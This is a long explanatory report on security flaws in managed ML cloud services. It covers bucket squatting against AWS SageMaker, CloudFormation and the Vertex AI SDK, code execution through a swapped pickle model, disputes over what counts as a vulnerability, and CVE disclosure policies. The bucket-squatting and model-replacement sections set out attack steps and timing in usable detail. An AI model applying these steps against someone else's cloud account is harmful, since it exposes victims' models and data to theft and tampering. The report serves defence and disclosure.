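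## Predictable bucket names that let outsiders receive or replace a model

Several AWS and Google services used to upload customers' files to a bucket without checking who owned it. The bucket's name followed a fixed rule, so an outsider could predict it, create the bucket first and receive the files. A signature can reveal that someone has changed a stored file, but it doesn't control who receives it.

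Security researchers use the term bucket squatting for creating a storage bucket under a name that another customer's software will use. The attacker needs no rights in the victim's account, and no employee has to download a malicious model or click a link.

### How a stranger can own the expected bucket

No two S3 buckets can have the same name, even if they belong to different customers on different continents. Google's Cloud Storage has the same rule. AWS points out that when a customer deletes a bucket, another account can claim its name.

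A service that creates buckets for its customers therefore can't give them all the same name, such as "staging". Developers usually build the name from a fixed phrase, the customer's account or project ID, and the region, which is the group of data centres the customer has chosen. This makes the name unique and lets the software work it out again without storing it, but anyone else who knows the ID can work it out too.

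Before uploading a file, the software typically checks whether the bucket exists and creates it if it doesn't. This check doesn't identify who created the bucket. Suppose the insurance company starts training models in a new region, where an attacker has already created a bucket with the expected name. The company's software treats the bucket as the company's own and uploads a model to it. To avoid this, the software would have to check that the bucket belongs to the company's account or project.

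To receive the victim's files, an attacker who has taken the bucket name must also change the bucket's permissions so that the victim can write to it. Outsiders have no access to a bucket by default, so without this change the upload would fail, and the attacker would only have stopped the victim from using the service.

On AWS, the victim's own role must also permit the upload, because cross-account access needs permission on both sides. Broad roles usually permit it. AWS policies identify a bucket by name, without an account number, so a policy that allows writing to any bucket with "sagemaker" in its name also covers a stranger's matching bucket, unless the policy separately restricts the owner.

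### Six AWS services with the same weakness

Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* describes squatting flaws in six AWS services. The researchers reported them to AWS in February 2024 and presented them that August at the security conferences Black Hat USA and DEF CON. They had noticed that CloudFormation created a bucket for its templates the first time they used it in a new region, and that the bucket names differed only in the region.

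CloudFormation's bucket names were not easy to guess. Each contained a code of 12 letters and digits that was unique to the account, so there were

36¹² ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁸

possible codes. An attacker who created a million buckets with different codes would have had about one chance in 4.7 trillion of matching a particular account. The researchers couldn't find a way to calculate the code from the account ID either.

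But an account had the same code in every region, so one leaked bucket name was enough to predict the others. People had posted such names in public code and error reports. Kadkoda, Katchinskiy and Itach found about 1,000 of these codes in open-source projects, according to their conference slides, *Breaching AWS Accounts Through Shadow Resources*.

Four of the other services used the account ID instead of a secret code. AWS does not consider account IDs confidential, and Aqua's search of GitHub returned 157,000 results containing one. Aqua argues that customers should treat the IDs as secrets. That would make squatting harder, but many IDs are already public and customers can't easily change them.

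| Service | Customer-specific part of the bucket name | What a squatter could do | AWS confirmed the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudFormation | Secret code | Read and alter templates, possibly adding an administrator role | March 2024, completed in June |
| Service Catalog | Secret code | Alter the templates of approved products | June 2024 |
| Glue | Account ID | Run code in data-processing jobs | March 2024 |
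| EMR | Account ID | Insert malicious code into notebooks | March 2024 |
| SageMaker | Account ID | Read and alter training data | March 2024 |
| CodeStar | Account ID | Prevent the customer from creating projects | No separate fix, because AWS had closed the service to new customers |

The SageMaker flaw was in Canvas, a tool that lets business analysts build models without writing code. When a user set up Canvas, SageMaker created a bucket named after the region and the account ID. An attacker could create that bucket first, open it to the public and give the victim full access to it.

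From then on, Canvas would save to the attacker's bucket every dataset the user created or imported. If an analyst at the insurance company imported a table of past claims, the attacker would get a copy. The attacker could also edit the table before Canvas read it back for training. Relabelling fraudulent claims as honest ones, for instance, might cause the company to train a model that misses a certain type of fraud. Canvas would still work normally, so the analyst would have little reason to look for the cause in a storage bucket.

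Aqua demonstrated data theft and manipulation in Canvas, but not code execution or theft of a finished model. The attacker had to know the customer's account ID and claim the bucket name before the customer first used Canvas in that region, and could then only wait for the customer to start.

An attacker could improve these odds by claiming the bucket name in every region the victim had not yet used, which is the "monopoly" in Aqua's title. S3 returns a specific error for a bucket that doesn't exist, so the attacker could test whether a name was still free. AWS had 33 regions at the time, and even if a customer had buckets in all of them, an attacker could wait for AWS to open another. Aqua found organisations with Glue buckets in two, three or four regions, which suggests that companies do expand into new ones.

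AWS already had a working defence for EMR, but used it in only one of the places that needed it. When AWS created the role for a new EMR Studio, it included a condition that the bucket must belong to the customer's own account, so the attempt to use a squatter's bucket failed with an error. Customers who wrote their own role could copy a list of permissions from AWS's console, but that list left out the condition, so anyone who used it as written was exposed.

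The Glue flaw was harder for a victim to notice. After an attacker altered a script, AWS's console kept showing a cached copy of the old version while Glue ran the new one. The customer would see the malicious code only if they opened the script for editing.

### How AWS repaired its services

AWS changed the services so that they no longer use a bucket an attacker has claimed. If a bucket's name is taken, the service adds a number to it or asks the user to choose another. After the first fix to CloudFormation, an attacker could still block customers from using the service. AWS fixed that in June.

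In SC Media's *Critical vulnerabilities in 6 AWS services disclosed at Black Hat USA* (2024), an AWS spokesperson confirmed the fix and said that customers did not have to do anything. AWS could correct the flaw for everyone at once because the code that chose the bucket ran in its own services. After Aqua's later finding about SageMaker's default roles, by contrast, customers had to restrict the old roles themselves.

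It is less clear whether anyone had used the flaws. AWS told Aqua it was still confirming the results of its investigations and would contact any affected customers, but Aqua does not report the outcome.

The repairs did not cover third-party software written for AWS. Aqua found open-source projects that create buckets named with a fixed prefix and the customer's account ID. Some stop with an error if the name is taken, but others upload their files to the existing bucket. One script had further checks but skipped them if it could list the bucket's contents, a permission an attacker could grant.

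### The flaw in Vertex AI Experiments

In February 2026, Google disclosed CVE-2026-2473, a bucket squatting flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, which records training runs so that engineers can compare them. According to Google Cloud's bulletin, an attacker could create predictably named buckets in advance and then steal another customer's models, poison them or run code in that customer's environment. Google rated the flaw's severity as high.

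The flaw affected versions of the Vertex AI SDK for Python from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, lists the flaw under the SDK's package and recommends upgrading, although Google's bulletin says that customers do not need to act.

Google has not published the steps of the attack, but the SDK's release notes evidently describe the fix. According to Google Cloud's *Changelog*, version 1.133.0 (8 January 2026) began requiring users to specify a storage location or a staging bucket when saving a model to an Experiment. Before that, the SDK presumably selected a bucket automatically if the user hadn't named one.

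GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, credits Omer Amiad with reporting the flaw. In its record, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". The record contains no demonstration, so it doesn't show how difficult the attack would have been in practice.

### Receiving another customer's upload

*Pickle in the Middle* describes the same kind of attack on a different part of Vertex AI in much more detail. Hadad studied the SDK function that uploads a model to the Model Registry. If the user did not name a staging bucket, the function built a bucket name from the project ID, a fixed phrase and the region. It then checked whether the bucket existed, but not whether it belonged to the user's project.

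Hadad created the bucket in advance from the attacker's project and gave three rights to anyone with a Google Cloud identity. The right to view the bucket let the SDK's check find it, and the right to add files let the victim's upload succeed. The right to read files let Vertex AI's service agent fetch the model afterwards. The victim ran ordinary upload code and made no configuration mistake.

At this point the attacker has the model. If they do nothing more, the service agent fetches the original file and the victim's endpoint works as expected, so the insurance company would lose its claims model without seeing anything go wrong. It might notice that the registry entry points to a bucket missing from its own list, but few people would have a reason to compare the two.

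An attacker can steal the model this way whatever its file format, and does not need to act quickly. Replacing the model is harder because Vertex AI makes its own copy of the files, and later changes to the bucket have no effect.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

To run code through the replaced model, Hadad used pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects such as trained models. Pickle saves an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and these can include calling a named function with given inputs.

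Some objects can't be rebuilt by copying their data alone, so Python lets programmers define how to reconstruct them. An attacker can use this feature to specify a function unrelated to the model, such as one that runs a program, and Python will call it while loading the file.

Checking the type of the loaded object, such as whether it is a classifier, doesn't protect a serving program, because the attacker's function runs before loading finishes and the program has an object to check. Joblib, a Python library that people often use to save machine-learning models, relies on pickle and has the same problem. The documentation for both libraries includes a warning about this.

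In Hadad's test, the victim uploaded a joblib file and the attacker replaced it with another. When the victim deployed the model, Google's serving container loaded the replacement, and the attacker's code sent out the access token that let Hadad read other deployments' models.

A model format that stores only numbers would have prevented the code from running, but an attacker could still have stolen the model or replaced its weights with ones that might make it give wrong answers in cases the attacker chose.

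### A margin of one second

The attacker had to replace the file after the victim uploaded it and before the service agent read it. In the CloudFormation attack this was easy, because users had to fill in several more screens between uploading a template and deploying it. On Vertex AI, the whole process took about two and a half seconds, so Hadad used a Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs automatically in response to an event, in this case the arrival of a file in the bucket.

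| Time since upload | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The victim's SDK uploads the model (601 bytes) | |
| 804 ms | The attacker's function detects the file | 804 ms |
| 1,433 ms | The function replaces it with a malicious file (2,945 bytes) | 629 ms |
| 2,460 ms | Vertex AI's service agent reads the replacement | 1,027 ms |

The attacker finished with a margin of

2,460 − 1,433 = 1,027 ms

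or about one second. Most of the time before that went on noticing the file. Since the replacement itself took 629 ms, the attacker had to detect the upload within 2,460 − 629 = 1,831 ms. At the same speeds, a program that looked in the bucket once every five seconds would have been in time for only about 37% of uploads (1.831 ÷ 5), which explains why Hadad preferred an automatic trigger.

One second is plenty of time for a program, but the measurements come from a single published run with a tiny model. Hadad's function downloaded the original file before replacing it, which would take longer with a model of several gigabytes. The service agent might also start reading sooner or later than it did in the test. An attacker who failed to replace the file in time would still have the stolen model.

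### Which customers were exposed

The attack worked only if the default staging bucket did not yet exist in the region, because an attacker can't take a name that is in use. New projects were therefore exposed. Established projects were also exposed if they moved into another region, or if they had always chosen their own bucket names and then once forgot to specify one.

The user also had to rely on the SDK's default bucket, and the attacker had to know the project ID. To run code, the attacker then had to wait for the victim to deploy the model.

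These conditions make it difficult to attack a specific company on a specific day. They are less of an obstacle to an attacker with no particular target, who could collect many project IDs, create the corresponding buckets and wait for an upload. Hadad did not estimate how many projects met the conditions, so the number of customers at risk is unknown.

### A random name and an ownership check

Hadad reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google gave it top priority and top severity within five days. It released a first fix on 31 March, in version 1.144.0 of the SDK, and a second on 15 April, in version 1.148.0.

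The first fix added a random value to the end of the bucket's name, so an attacker could no longer work out the name from the project ID. Google describes the new names as "less predictable" in its release notes. The second fix made the SDK check who owns the bucket. Google Cloud's *Changelog* describes this check, in the entry for version 1.148.0, as a measure "to prevent bucket squatting in Model.upload()".

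Each fix covers a weakness in the other. A random name protects the customer only while attackers don't know it, and CloudFormation's secret codes leaked even though nobody could have guessed them. The ownership check works even if the attacker knows the name. But with the check alone, an attacker could still disrupt customers by creating a bucket with the predictable name, which the SDK would have to refuse. With a random name, the attacker doesn't know which bucket to create.

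Google had also added warnings about pickle to the SDK on 4 March, the day before Hadad's report. They came in version 1.140.0, one of the two versions in which he confirmed the attack. The release notes describe them as safeguards against running code when the SDK loads a pickled model. They would probably not have helped here, because Google's serving container, not the SDK on the victim's computer, loaded the malicious file.

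### One function fixed while another stayed vulnerable

Google had repaired Experiments in January, but the upload function still had the same type of flaw in March.

| | Saving a model to an Experiment | Uploading a model to the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable SDK versions | 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0 | 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 confirmed |
| First fix | 1.133.0, 8 January 2026 | 1.144.0, 31 March 2026 |
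| What the first fix did | Required the user to specify a location or bucket | Added a random value to the bucket's name |
| Further fix | None listed | 1.148.0, 15 April 2026, ownership check |
| Public disclosure | 20 February 2026 | 16 June 2026 |

Customers who upgraded to 1.133.0 because of the February bulletin would still have been exposed when uploading a model, as would those who installed 1.139.0, which Google released four days after the bulletin.

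The upload flaw almost certainly affected more versions than the two Hadad names. He tested 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 because 1.140.0 was the latest at the time. Google released three more versions before it changed the bucket names, and nothing in their release notes suggests an earlier fix.

The flaw may also be several years old. Hadad found it in a function called `stage_local_data_in_gcs`, and a function with that name appears in October 2021 in GitHub's *feat* (2021), a record of changes that let the SDK upload models from a user's own computer. A description of the upload feature on GitHub lists "Create staging GCS bucket if needed" as a step (GCS is Google Cloud Storage). This matches the behaviour Hadad exploited, but it doesn't show how the function chose the bucket's name in 2021 or whether it checked who owned the bucket.

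Neither Google nor Hadad has said whether Experiments used this same function. Google's January fix would make sense if it did, because requiring users to specify a location would have stopped Experiments from relying on the function's default bucket while leaving the function unchanged for uploads. But the fix would make equal sense if Experiments had its own copy of the code, or separate code with the same mistake.

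In either case, Google fixed the reported route to the flaw but left the predictable bucket name in uploads. A search of the SDK for other code that created buckets should have found it, since the code was public and the pattern had been well known since Aqua's 2024 talk. Google may have searched and missed this function, or may still have been searching when Hadad's report arrived.

Hadad used a large language model for a search of this kind. He told it to look for particular patterns in the SDK's code and gradually narrowed its focus until it found places where a user's input or a project's details determined which cloud resource the SDK used. He wrote that analysis that used to take days was now significantly faster, but he did not name the model, give a time for this case or say how many false leads it produced. His account is evidence that a language model helped an experienced researcher,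 but it does not show that the model could have found and tested the flaw alone.

The method is well suited to bucket squatting because the mistake follows a recognisable pattern in code. The code builds a bucket name from an ID, checks that the bucket exists, and uploads to it. Attackers can search published SDKs for this pattern as easily as defenders can, and both can use a public bulletin about one such flaw as a starting point.

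### Reserved names on AWS

AWS has since introduced a way to avoid the problem altogether. *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (AWS, 12 March 2026) announced that customers can create buckets under names reserved for their own account and region. Each name ends in a suffix containing the account ID and region, and S3 rejects attempts by other accounts to use it.

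An attacker who knows the account ID can still predict the bucket's name but can't create the bucket. A service like Canvas could therefore keep a simple naming rule without needing a secret code.

heise online's *AWS S3* reported that this "ends bucket squatting for new buckets". That is true only of buckets created with the new option, which customers have to choose. Software that creates buckets under the old rules still shares one pool of names with everyone else. Customers also can't rename an existing bucket to give it a reserved name, so they have to create a new one and presumably move the files and update every program that uses them.

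Administrators can set a policy that allows employees to create buckets only under reserved names, according to AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*. This might break older software that creates its own buckets, though the company could use the resulting errors to find the programs it needs to update.

Google's published fixes are narrower and change how the Vertex AI SDK chooses and checks a bucket. Bucket names in Cloud Storage must still be unique across all customers, and neither the SDK's release notes nor the platform's security bulletins mention reserved names like those on AWS. Another program that uses a predictable bucket name on Google Cloud could therefore still have the flaw, unless its developers have added their own ownership check.

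Customers of both providers can reduce the risk without waiting for the naming system to change. Hadad recommends specifying a staging bucket whenever a model comes from outside Cloud Storage. This also helps with older SDK versions, provided the company owns the bucket it specifies. On AWS, Aqua advises adding a condition to each role that limits it to buckets in the company's own account. The condition applies to every program that runs under the role, including unchecked open-source tools. It can also block legitimate work, because some AWS services use AWS-owned accounts to store files that customers need. The company therefore has to test the condition first and allow exceptions.

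## Who decides what counts as a flaw, and who repairs it

AWS and Google accepted that sending a customer's files to a stranger's bucket was a flaw, and both repaired it. When XM Cyber reported that a read-only user could open a root shell on a Ray cluster, Google said the service was working as intended. No independent body routinely settles such disagreements. Providers publish flaws through CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that numbers each flaw, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon assign the numbers for their own products. The provider therefore usually decides first whether a report describes a flaw, though researchers can publish their findings either way.

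A provider normally repairs what it calls a vulnerability. If it calls the same behaviour a configuration issue, each customer has to find and change the setting.

### Four categories and three tests

A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone do what the product is supposed to prevent, as when Google's SDK uploaded models to a bucket without checking who owned it. A misconfiguration is a customer's mistake in setting up a product that works correctly, as it would be if the insurance company accidentally gave a contractor access to the payroll files.

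An unsafe default, such as SageMaker's older quick-setup role, is a provider-chosen setting that gives more access than most customers need or notice. Documented intended behaviour is an effect that the provider designed and told customers about, such as the broad access that comes with permission to create custom jobs on Vertex AI.

The same behaviour can move from one category to another without any change to the product. Once a provider adds a warning to its documentation, an unsafe default becomes documented behaviour, and a customer who leaves it in place appears to have made a mistake. Three tests make the categories easier to apply:

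1. Does the caller gain rights that nobody granted? If not, the customer has at most given someone too much access.
2. Did the provider document the behaviour beforehand? A warning written after a researcher's report helps later customers, but earlier ones had no chance to act on it.
3. Can the customer turn it off? If not, only the provider can repair it, whatever either side calls it.

A behaviour that lets the caller gain rights is a vulnerability if the documentation doesn't mention it and the customer can't prevent it. It is an unsafe default if the provider had switched it on but the customer could have prevented it.

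### Applying the tests to three disputed cases

The Ray case passes the first test easily. An administrator who gives an auditor the Viewer role has not agreed to let the auditor change BigQuery tables, but Shparaga and Hasson found that the auditor could do so with the token from the head node.

Google had documented the shell more than a year before the researchers published. A December 2024 copy of Google Cloud's *Monitor your Ray cluster on Vertex AI* describes it as a debugging tool and refers readers to Google Cloud's general guide, *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell*. According to that guide, commands in a shell run with the job's service account, but anyone who opens a shell needs permission to create, view and cancel custom jobs, plus `actAs` if the job uses a custom account. Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that reaching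 a cluster through its public endpoint requires at least the User role, which is stronger than Viewer.

In XM Cyber's research, a viewer could open a shell without the User role or permission to create jobs. Google could reply that the shell guide's rules cover training jobs and that the User role applies to a different way of accessing the cluster. Both guides are undated, so their rules may be newer than the research. Even so, an administrator who read them would reasonably conclude that a viewer could not open a shell.

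Customers can limit what a stolen token can do by creating the cluster with a custom account that has fewer rights, but the viewer would still have root on the head node. On an ordinary training job, the shell exists only if the job's creator enables it, but no such setting appears in the guide to creating Ray clusters. This is a vulnerability by the three tests, despite Google's answer.

Even if Google fixed the issue, some customers might still have to recreate their clusters. Google Cloud does not automatically upgrade existing Ray clusters, because that would interrupt running work, and it recommends deleting and recreating them at least every 30 days. A fix to the console or the permission check could reach all customers at once, but existing clusters would not receive a fix to the head node's software.

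Azure's storage scripts are harder to classify. The user in Orca Security's test clearly gained rights, going from storage access alone to Owner of the subscription. Microsoft added its warning about storage access only after Orca's report, so the warning doesn't count as prior documentation. Customers could turn off single sign-on, which had supplied the Owner's token, but could not stop Azure from keeping executable scripts in the storage account.

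Microsoft held that access to storage already implied access to the machines, but Orca Security argued that its attack worked "under default, supported setups". Orca has the better argument for customers who set up their workspaces before the warning, though the general risk is documented behaviour for those who did so afterwards.

Microsoft had taken a similar position two years earlier, when Orca reported that someone with access to storage could reach other resources through Azure Functions. Microsoft's *Best practices regarding Azure Storage Keys, Azure Functions* (2023) said that customers can grant overly broad permissions and that the report was "not a security issue". Microsoft still planned to change how the Functions tools use storage accounts.

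Microsoft did treat one route to the same storage as a flaw. When NetSPI showed that a user with the Reader role could obtain the storage key, Microsoft promptly fixed the permissions. The key let someone with read-only access to the workspace change its files, while the user in Orca's case already had permission to change them. Microsoft apparently counts unauthorized access to the storage as a flaw, but not what people can do with access a customer has given them.

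The first test is less conclusive for SageMaker's older default role. The role's permissions were in a policy in the customer's own account, so formally the customer had granted them. But a customer who used the quick setup may never have decided that a notebook should be able to overwrite every bucket. Any administrator could read and narrow the policy, so the role was an unsafe default rather than a hidden fault.

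AWS's own rules don't make clear whether this counts as a flaw. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* excludes "non-default configuration or changes made using valid credentials that were correctly authorized". The first part doesn't apply, because the broad role was the default. The second part might, because the malicious model in Aqua's test used the role's valid credentials to change the scripts.

### Who should have chosen the permissions

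Providers have good reasons for making customers responsible for permissions. AWS can't know whether a company wants its notebooks to read a particular bucket, and a very narrow default would stop many ordinary jobs from working. If every excessive permission counted as a vulnerability, providers would have to publish a flaw whenever an administrator gave someone too much access. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI shared responsibility* describes the same division, in which Google secures the infrastructure and gives customers tools to protect their data, code and models.

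Researchers answer that many customers never made the choice the provider holds them responsible for. The provider wrote the default role or created the service agent, and it knows better than a new customer what each permission allows. It can also correct a default once, whereas thousands of customers would each have to discover the problem. AWS narrowed its role for new customers after Aqua's report, so the service evidently did not need every customer to grant the older role's full access.

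Researchers and providers both have an interest in whether a problem is called a vulnerability. Many of the researchers work for firms that sell products for finding excessive permissions, and a "vulnerability" attracts more attention than advice about settings. A provider that accepts the label may have to repair the product, publish a bulletin and pay the finder. The published tests and documentation are therefore better evidence than what either side calls the problem.

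Customers still need to know who is responsible for the repair, and they can't always tell from whether the vendor calls the finding a vulnerability. Microsoft said the behavior Orca reported was intended, but changed its service anyway. AWS called the flaws in its SDK vulnerabilities and left customers to install the updates.

### Where the repairs took place

Some repairs needed no work from customers. On 9 May 2024, Microsoft fixed several flaws in Azure Machine Learning that allowed request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Security firms including Wiz had found the flaws, according to Microsoft's *Month Archives* (2024).

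Google repaired another service with predictable bucket names, Vertex AI Search for Commerce, which online shops use for product search. According to vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability records, an attacker who knew a customer's project number could read and change the catalogue data the customer was importing. Google fixed the flaw on its own servers by 27 April 2026, less than two weeks after adding the ownership check to model uploads.

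Tenable's *TRA-2026-10* (2026) describes a flaw in Google's Workbench notebooks that could send a user's access token to an attacker after the user clicked a button. Tenable reported it on 23 November 2025. Google accepted it as a serious bug ten days later and paid a reward in January. The fix blocks the settings the attack relied on and removes a vulnerable startup script, but only from new notebook images.

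When the flaw is in an SDK, the provider can write the fix, but customers have to install it. Patch Day Alert's *Two AWS bugs you'd never have heard about* describes a second SageMaker flaw from February 2026, CVE-2026-1778. Code for the Triton serving program had turned off certificate checks for all later secure connections, so someone who could intercept the traffic could replace a model during a download. This flaw probably explains the advice about certificates in OSV's entry for the other February flaw.

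The table sorts the disclosures by what the provider did. Some entries have a second outcome in brackets.

| Outcome | Vertex AI | SageMaker and related AWS services | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider repaired its service | ModeLeak, at least in part; Workbench token theft; bucket names in Search for Commerce | Notebook takeover; bucket squatting in Canvas and other services | Reader's access to storage keys; exposed keys and machine certificate; request forgery; four CVEs from 2025 |
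| Customer has to update software | Bucket squatting in Experiments and model uploads; script injection in notebooks | Forgeable or missing file checks; missing certificate checks | None found |
| Default changed for new users only | None found | Quick-setup role; default roles for Glue and EMR | None confirmed (Microsoft promised to turn off single sign-on by default) |
| Documentation changed | Rights of the Agent Engine service agent (Google also changed ADK deployment) | None confirmed | Code execution through the storage account (Microsoft also introduced snapshots) |
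| No change announced | Ray Viewer; malicious updates to Agent Engine | Startup scripts that use a notebook's role | None found |

A provider's repair to its own service protects customers more reliably than the other outcomes, because it also covers those who never read about the flaw. The other changes leave some customers exposed until they act.

### When a hosted flaw gets a CVE number

For years, providers seldom published a flaw in a hosted service, one that runs entirely on the provider's machines, unless customers had to act. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) traced this to a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE number for a cloud flaw if resolving it required action by customers or others in the industry.

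Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024 to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install (*Toward greater transparency*, 2024). The announcement cites a newer CVE rule under which providers "should" publish a flaw, but are not required to, if it could cause significant harm or if others need to act or assess their risk.

Google Cloud adopted a similar policy in late 2024 (Kovacs, *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft and Google both label records that require no customer action "exclusively-hosted-service". They still followed these policies in 2026. In May, Microsoft published eight CVEs for hosted services together (Security Point Break, 2026), and a Google Cloud bulletin described a critical flaw that Google had patched on 11 September.

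AWS's policy is narrower in one respect. As of September 2026, AWS issued a CVE only if a flaw affected a publicly available product, scored at least 4.0 out of 10 for severity, and either required customers to act or assess the possible impact or could become public. If AWS's own staff found a serious flaw in a hosted service and repaired it before anyone else knew, the policy might not require a CVE. Microsoft published CVE-2025-49747 in that situation, after one of its own employees found a flaw that nobody had disclosed.

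AWS may publish more than these conditions require. Its *Vulnerability management* says that AWS discloses flaws with "actual or potential customer impact" through both bulletins and CVEs. AWS classifies its bulletins as either important, meaning they need attention, or informational. The bulletin feed holds only the last 30 days of posts, so a company that starts following it has to look through the archive for older flaws.

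Patch Day Alert argues that a company following only Microsoft's monthly updates, NVD and the US government's list of exploited flaws would have missed the February SageMaker bugs. It also warns that NVD entries may lack severity scores. But it quotes NVD scores for both bugs, so a company watching NVD for the SageMaker SDK could have found them. The list of exploited flaws would not have helped, because it includes a flaw only after documented attacks.

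None of these policies covers behaviour that the provider classes as intended. The behaviour in the Ray case could give a viewer access to a project's data and still not qualify for a CVE, because Google did not accept it as a vulnerability.

### Four Azure flaws in four sentences

Microsoft published four CVEs for Azure Machine Learning in 2025. It described each flaw in one sentence, naming a type of weakness that "allows an authorized attacker to elevate privileges over a network".

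| CVE | Published in 2025 | Weakness | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30390 | 30 April | Improper authorisation | 9.9 |
| CVE-2025-49746 | 18 July | Improper authorisation | 9.9 |
| CVE-2025-49747 | 18 July | Missing authorisation | 9.9 |
| CVE-2025-47995 | 18 July | Weak authentication | 6.5 |

MITRE's *Azure ML Compute Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official record for the April flaw, rates the attack as easy. The attacker needed only an account with few rights and did not have to trick anyone into clicking. The flaw could affect resources beyond the faulty component and seriously damage their secrecy, accuracy and availability. MITRE's *Azure Machine Learning Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) gives CVE-2025-49747 the same ratings.

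CVE-2025-47995 has a lower score because an attacker could use it to read information but not change anything, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-47995* (2025). Rewterz's *Multiple Microsoft Azure Products Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the score as 6.5. STAR Labs lists it as 8.8, but the individual ratings on its page also give a score of 6.5.

The records do not show which part of the service was at fault, how long the flaw existed or whether an attacker could reach another customer's data. The flaw's rating indicates effects beyond the faulty component, but those effects might reach another customer's workspace or only a storage account belonging to the same customer.

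If the insurance company reads the full advisory for CVE-2025-49747, reproduced in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-49747* (2025), it learns that Microsoft has "fully mitigated" the flaw and published the CVE for transparency. That addresses the company's future risk, but the advisory contains almost nothing that would help it investigate what happened before the fix. The company can't tell whether to replace its storage keys, retrain a model that someone might have altered, or search its logs for a particular month.

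The company could still look for general signs of an attack. NetSPI recommends checking Azure's activity log for unexpected requests to list a workspace's secrets or its storage account's keys. This might reveal an intruder who used one of these four flaws to obtain keys, but finding nothing would not rule out an attack by another route.

### What "no customer action" means

Google's bulletins often tell customers that they don't need to do anything. This can mean that Google has repaired the service, but it doesn't rule out that some customers were affected. In July 2026, Google Cloud said this about a critical flaw in BigQuery, Dataform and Colab Enterprise that could let an attacker take over another customer's code repository. Google's repair would stop further takeovers but might not remove malicious code that someone had already added, so a cautious customer would still review its repositories.

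A statement that customers need not act is harder to understand when the fix is in software they install. On 20 February 2026, Google published two bulletins about the Vertex AI SDK. For the bucket squatting flaw in Experiments, Google said customers did not need to act, although the only fix it described was in version 1.133.0 of the SDK. For CVE-2026-2472, which let an attacker hide a script in evaluation results or datasets and run it in a victim's notebook, Google told customers to update to version 1.131.0 or later.

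A company that installed exactly 1.131.0 would have fixed the notebook flaw but still had a version that Google listed as vulnerable to bucket squatting. Google may also have added protection on its servers, which would justify the advice, but it doesn't mention any in the bulletin. Installing 1.133.0 or later was safer, despite the bulletin's wording.

### Whether anyone exploited the flaws

There is no public record of an attacker exploiting any of the flaws in managed training services described here. Microsoft's advisory for CVE-2025-49747 lists it as not exploited, and STAR Labs gives the same status for the other three Azure flaws. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-49746* (2025) reproduces a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". Patch Day Alert found neither of the February SageMaker flaws on the government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and Unit 42 reported no real attacks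 using Google's upload flaw.

These statements are weaker evidence than they seem. CISA assessed CVE-2025-30390 two days after Microsoft published it, and an outside agency would normally depend on public reports or on what the provider told it. Forecasts of future attacks are no better as evidence of past ones. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-30390* (2025) shows that Microsoft rated exploitation of this flaw "more likely", and in June 2026 a statistical model still gave it a 0.8% chance of exploitation within 30 days. Microsoft had repaired the service more than a year before that, so there was presumably nothing left to exploit.

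The provider can best tell whether anyone has exploited a flaw, because it holds the records of its own machines and can compare activity across customers. To detect bucket squatting, AWS or Google could search for buckets that have one customer's ID in their names but belong to another account. Neither company has published the results of such a search.

Providers sometimes report whether they found evidence of attacks. In September 2025, Google Cloud said in bulletins about its Looker data-analysis products that it had found no evidence of exploitation. Its Vertex AI bulletins contain no similar statement, so it is unclear whether Google looked for attacks and what its records could have shown. Microsoft has acknowledged attacks on a hosted service, in a case that SecurityWeek reported in 2024. That makes its "not exploited" entries somewhat more credible, though they mean only that Microsoft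 had not detected an attack.

Customers can check what happened in their own accounts, though probably not in a tenant project, if they kept the relevant logs.

Outside researchers, who found most of these flaws, can prove that an attack works but can rarely tell whether anyone has already used it. AWS allows them to test only accounts they own or have permission to use, and tells them to stop and report if they come across user data. These rules protect customers' privacy, but they also bar researchers from searching other customers' accounts for signs of earlier attacks.

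## What control a lab gives up and what it can keep

A lab that doesn't want a provider to run its training jobs can still rent the provider's machines. It starts ordinary virtual machines, installs its own software for queuing jobs and storing models, and chooses the account each machine uses. The provider supplies the hardware, the network and the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines.

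The mechanism behind most of the flaws described so far usually exists on a rented machine too. Any program on the machine can request a token from its metadata server. But the lab sets the account's permissions, the network rules and the software image, so it can correct all three without waiting for the provider.

### Who trains on managed services

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of making a language model, when the model learns from a very large body of text. For the most capable models, it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning and serving need far fewer machines, and Unit 42 copied models and adapters from Vertex AI at these stages.

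The largest labs seem to run their own software for pre-training, on machines they rent or own. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes clusters that the company's engineers ran for models such as GPT-3. But that account is five years old, and announcements of newer computing deals tend to give the number of chips or the price, but not whose software schedules the jobs.

Providers offer managed services for this work. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports API-driven Slurm configuration* (2026) presents HyperPod, a SageMaker service for large clusters, as a way to develop language models and other foundation models. In December 2024, Amazon announced that it had trained its Nova models on HyperPod, and named Writer, Luma AI, Perplexity, Salesforce and Thomson Reuters as users. Unlike Amazon, these companies gave up some control to an outside provider, but the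 list doesn't show how many of them trained a large model from scratch, because HyperPod can also be used for fine-tuning.

HyperPod also gives its customers more control than an ordinary SageMaker job does, though less than a lab has over its own stack. Customers can choose the shared file systems and decide which machines people log in to, which ones compute, and which ones run Slurm, a widely used program for queuing jobs on a cluster.

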